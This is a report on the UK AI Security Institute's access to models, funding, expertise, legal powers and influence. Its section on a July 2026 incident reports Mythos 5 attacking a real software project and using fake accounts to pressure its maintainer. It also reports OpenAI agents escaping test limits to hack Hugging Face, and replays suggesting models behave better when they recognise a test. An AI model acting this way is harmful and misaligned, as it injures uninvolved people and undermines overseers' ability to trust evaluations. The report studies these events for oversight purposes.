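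Anthropic appears to have resumed sharing too. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to the date on its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two days later the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the accompanying technical document in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and listed a section on testing by the institute. The institute almost certainly had a version of the models before the launch, since its results were ready so soon afterwards.

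That section is in the document's alignment chapter, so it is not evidence that the institute also tested the model's hacking skills before release. The Zero Energy results published on 1 December covered only OpenAI's models, and the institute said it expected to test other companies' models.

### Why access could stop

No British law obliges a company to hand over a model, and neither the Bletchley statement of 2023 nor the company agreements of 2025 changed that. A company can therefore withhold a model for commercial reasons, or because its own government asks it to, and the institute cannot penalise it. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, said in response to the Mythos 5.1 decision that such an institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

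The institute also has few alternatives when a company refuses it access to a model. Developers do not tell its testers how they train their models, so the testers can't predict a withheld model's likely behaviour from its training and have to wait for access.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are a partial substitute for special access. The institute estimated in the summer of 2026 that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testers who lost all special access could still study dangerous abilities in open models, but only several months after the leading companies had built them. That would be too late to warn a developer before launch. Several months was also a long time in 2026, when less than eight months passed between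 the first success on The Last Ones and the defeat of Zero Energy.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers, which would have given it a statutory footing. The government had still not passed such a law by December 2026.

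In September 2026, the month of the dispute with Washington, a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November, Burnham urged governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks on AI.

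Parliament could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, which would stop a company from choosing to skip the tests. But British law could not release an American company from an American export order. A company caught between the two governments would probably delay its British launch, and British users would have to wait. An international agreement that included the United States could address this conflict directly, but it will take longer to negotiate, and until then the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies and the White House.

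### Money, staff and leadership

The government increased the institute's funding soon after the dispute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced a package of AI measures four days before the Budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the package included an additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a new national laboratory on AI and biological threats.

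The extra £120 million reportedly brings the institute's total to £360 million, which implies that £240 million was already committed. The total almost certainly covers several years, because the institute's funding had been £66 million a year. The £120 million has no annual breakdown, so the yearly increase is unclear. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%. Over five years, it would add £24 million a year.

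Estimates of the institute's staff range from roughly 100 to around 250. The lower figure is close to the institute's own count of more than 100 technical staff, which leaves out people who work on policy, operations and administration. The higher figure probably includes everyone. If so, the two are compatible and aren't evidence that the workforce more than doubled.

Adam Beaumont was still the institute's director in December 2025, but de Zoete had taken over by September 2026. De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak on AI when the government was setting up the original taskforce. News reports called him the director in September and the chief executive in December.

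A reorganisation of departments has made the institute's place in government less clear. Its website still put it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 1 December. But Narayan's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), was published by the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office's press release that day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), named the institute as a joint publisher. A Cabinet Office spokesperson had also answered for the institute in the dispute over Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office is therefore the most likely new parent department. A move there would bring the institute closer to the prime minister, as the taskforce had been in 2023.

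## Outside judgements on whether expertise was built quickly

Within about three years, the British government went from employing one specialist in advanced AI to running a team that leading companies let attack their unreleased models. Other governments asked how it had managed this. Admirers conclude that a state starting with almost no AI researchers can build real capacity that quickly.

That lesson holds only if the government found good people and enough money, and if their work is sound. The institute must also be able to get information from companies and change what they do, and it must outlast its founders. Other governments must be able to repeat the method, or the lesson applies only to Britain in 2023.

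### People and money

In *The Codemakers*, Bektimirova interviewed Herbie Bradley, a former member of the institute's technical staff who helped set it up, about what governments can learn from it about state capacity. Bradley told CEPA that the institute's success came from "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, agree with him about the talent.

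The AI Security Institute reports annual funding of £66 million, or about $88 million. That is nearly nine times the roughly $10 million that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the American institute is now called, will receive this year. The usual comparison exaggerates the gap by using a multi-year total for the UK, as the New York Times did when it set £360 million against the American figure for one year.

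The institute has hired people with better-paid options, although critics of the model point to its low pay. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate who leads its red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco. Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, described his reasons in *Reflections on AISI*, on naml.us. He had expected to give up technical research when he joined, because he thought companies' access to models and computing power made them the best place for it. He later called this "a bad take". He wrote that safety teams inside companies tend to pursue a narrow range of ideas, which leaves plenty for independent researchers to do. He still thinks companies are the easiest place for some work, such as research that needs full access to the inside of the newest models.

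### Quality of the work

The Ada Lovelace Institute's change of view is good evidence because it began as a critic. In May 2024 it wrote that the British approach was "so far failing to provide appropriate assurance" that AI systems were safe. In July 2026 it concluded that the AI Security Institute had built world-class technical capacity, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute's main complaint was still that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation.

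In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise in testing and research.

Other praise is less independent than it looks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute had found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but they took this from the annual report of the institute's department. Cavanaugh also co-wrote a favourable commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, so the two articles are not separate judgements. The CEPA article was written by someone who held a fellowship named after Google, whose models the institute tests.

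Outsiders have occasionally watched the testers at work. A New York Times reporter saw four of them send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. Davies's team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours.

Other organisations' choices of tools and partners may be better evidence of the institute's expertise than their statements. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, now run their tests on Inspect, the institute's free software. In July 2026 the institute and CAISI jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the institute reported that the model trailed the leading American ones. CAISI has direct access to American companies and would gain little from a weak partner.

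Secrecy makes all these judgements less certain. CEPA's article says the institute publishes its methods and findings, but The New York Times reported that it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Irving wrote that much of the institute's influence is behind the scenes and assured readers that it is real, but they cannot check this.

The institute has good reason to keep some of its work secret, since publishing a method for breaking a model's safeguards would help attackers. It can publish its tools more safely, and in June 2026 it released more of the software behind its evaluations. Other researchers can use these tools to check how the institute runs its tests, but not whether its unpublished results are right.

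### The July 2026 testing incident

The institute's precautions failed in July 2026. During a routine test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took what the institute called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

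Anthropic published its own account in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which is normal in such tests but makes containment more important, and the model had access to the internet. The institute's word "sustained" also suggests that nobody stopped the model promptly. This was a serious lapse for an organisation that assesses how well companies control their models.

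AI companies had similar trouble. In the same month, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, raised the incident with the AI minister in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what rules there were for reporting such incidents and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. The July failures suggest that skilled testers in general had underestimated how hard it is to contain the newest models, though this only partly excuses the institute.

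The institute handled the aftermath better. It disclosed the incident, although Britain has no general law requiring AI developers or testers to report such incidents, and it announced changes to its security and investigated the model's behaviour. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a replay of the scenario in which the only change was that the testers told the model its target was real and unrelated to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said that such an attack would be harmful when asked separately.

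Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising a test, and they might behave worse outside one. The institute published this finding, which gave other testers a reason to doubt reassuring results, including the institute's own. The public still has to rely on accounts by the institute and Anthropic, both of which had a stake in how the incident looked.

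### Power over companies

The Economist headlined an article "Britain is the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector". The comparison fits the institute's testing but not its powers. A food inspector can enter a kitchen without the owner's permission and have it closed, but the institute has no such powers over AI companies.

According to MLex, the Ada Lovelace Institute found a gap between identifying risks and preventing them, because the testers are disconnected from anyone who can act on their findings. It wants a dedicated regulator that could demand access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of any power to stop a release. It also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the government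 disagree about whether a model is safe. The work on GPT-5 in 2025 went well partly because OpenAI agreed that the weaknesses needed fixing.

The institute's defenders can reply that companies change their products without being ordered to. Davies told The New York Times that developers try to fix the problems his team reports and then return with their changes. CEPA's article credits the recruits from Google DeepMind and other companies with building trust. Companies may also be more open with testers who can't punish them, and OpenAI might not have shown an early prototype to a regulator. Parliament could keep this advantage by giving the legal powers to a separate regulator, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests, and leaving the technical work to the AI Security Institute.

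It is hard to know how much the institute's research has changed industry practice. Irving wrote that no developer had defences when the institute began studying AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is working against its users. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems for this purpose. He did not say that the institute's work caused this.

In October 2026 the government sought more power by proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the clause as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A month later the committee still listed the lack of legal powers over model access as a gap. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in the parliamentary magazine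 The House, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor thought it kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

The institute would still depend on Washington even if Britain passed a new law. In July 2026, University of Oxford researchers told MPs that Britain could not rely on keeping access to the most advanced systems. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reported that the Commons science committee was about to publish a similar warning that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies". Bradley was more confident, telling CEPA that the partnership with the US government was "very robust", but the White House's September request showed that this could change quickly.

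*Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) had argued in July that specialised strengths such as the institute give Britain something to offer the United States and China. Washington's quick reversal fits that argument, but lobbying by ministers may explain it equally well. The American body saw the new models first despite its much smaller budget. The companies are American, which mattered more than the size of the testing team.

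### The letter of November 2026

The institute has more influence over its own government than over companies. Irving recalled that in his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. By late 2026 the prime minister was quoting the institute's conclusions to Parliament.

On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors set out their concerns about the pace of AI development in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors thought this had brought "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "a lot closer in recent months". They were highly uncertain, but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.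 They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham published the letter the next day. He quoted it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He also wrote to the MPs that day (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

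Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, and planned to speak to OpenAI's chief executive (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). The timing suggests that Downing Street was already preparing to act and that the letter supplied the technical case.

This is strong evidence that Britain has gained expertise. In 2023 ministers relied largely on the companies to understand advanced AI. Three years later their own staff could give them a blunt assessment, and the prime minister repeated it to Parliament, including its uncertainty. The government was slower to act on it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham responded with the proposed Manchester Compact, but he acknowledged that the world could not wait for the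 G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. By early December he had not announced any new legal powers for the institute in response to the letter.

### Whether it will last

The institute has survived three prime ministers, a change of governing party, a new name and several changes of director. Irving's explanation was that officials tend to give a team more freedom when it uses the freedom it has to produce results. He wrote that the friction of working inside government had in many ways fallen during his time there. More often, a new organisation loses its freedom as the civil service starts applying its ordinary rules.

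Irving himself was leaving after about two years at the institute. He was returning to California for family reasons, to start a non-profit that studies alignment. He planned to stay on as an adviser and used the same post to advertise his job. Replacing him will test whether the institute can still attract people like him without the excitement of a launch. Some staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay long. But Jade Leung, who joined in 2023, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office.

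Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry more about the institute's purpose. Its privileged access is no longer certain, and other public bodies and American non-profits now compete with it. They suggest that it also help British companies that test and certify AI systems, though ministers would need to widen its remit. They also want it to do more research on ways to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. They warn against spreading the technical staff too thinly and say the institute should not become a funder of research, though it already funds research through the Alignment Project.

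On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs would be away for their party conferences. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." He demanded a reply by 15 September.

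One badly handled request doesn't prove that accountability is weak. The institute had not refused to meet, and the same committee, under its new name, praised it in November. But the complaint matters more than it would for an ordinary agency. Much of the institute's work is secret and no act of Parliament sets out its duties, so questioning by MPs is one of the few ways outsiders can examine it. The institute could easily fix the problem by answering committees promptly and briefing some members in private on work it can't publish.

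### Whether other governments can copy it

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, several of which had British help. After the tests of Mythos Preview, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) also reported her promise to publish advice on evaluating models at an international meeting in July. The meeting took place in Seoul, and the institute published an account of the best practice discussed there.

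Australia is the clearest example of a country copying the British institute. Leung visited in 2025 to meet government leaders. That November the Australian government announced its own AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million (roughly £15 million), according to the blog hey.paris. This is less than a quarter of what the British institute receives in a year. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template for others, though she had helped to organise Leung's visit. The two institutes agreed in May 2026 to work more closely together. The Australian institute opened only that year, so it is too early to say whether it has built similar expertise.

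Sceptics can argue that Britain's start was too unusual to repeat. Britain had Sunak's personal backing, Hogarth's industry contacts and Google DeepMind's headquarters nearby. Any prime minister can supply political will, freedom to operate and money, but talent, the fourth item on Bradley's list, is harder to find, and few capitals have a leading AI company nearby.

The United States shows that talent is not enough either. It has more AI researchers and companies than any other country, yet it gives CAISI far less money than Britain gives the institute. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists regulation as the first function of the EU's AI Office, and research and development as the first function of the British institute. The EU's legal powers have not guaranteed early access, as its cyber security agency's long wait for Mythos showed.

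Newcomers have the advantage of Inspect and the institute's other free tools, and they can learn from its published mistakes, including the July incident. But companies may not want to give early access to a dozen national testers with different methods. CEPA's article warned that overlapping tests could become a confusing patchwork, and Bradley doubted that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. A country that starts now could probably build a competent team in a few years, but it would have more trouble getting access to the models. It would help if each institute tested the risks it knows best and shared its results with the others.
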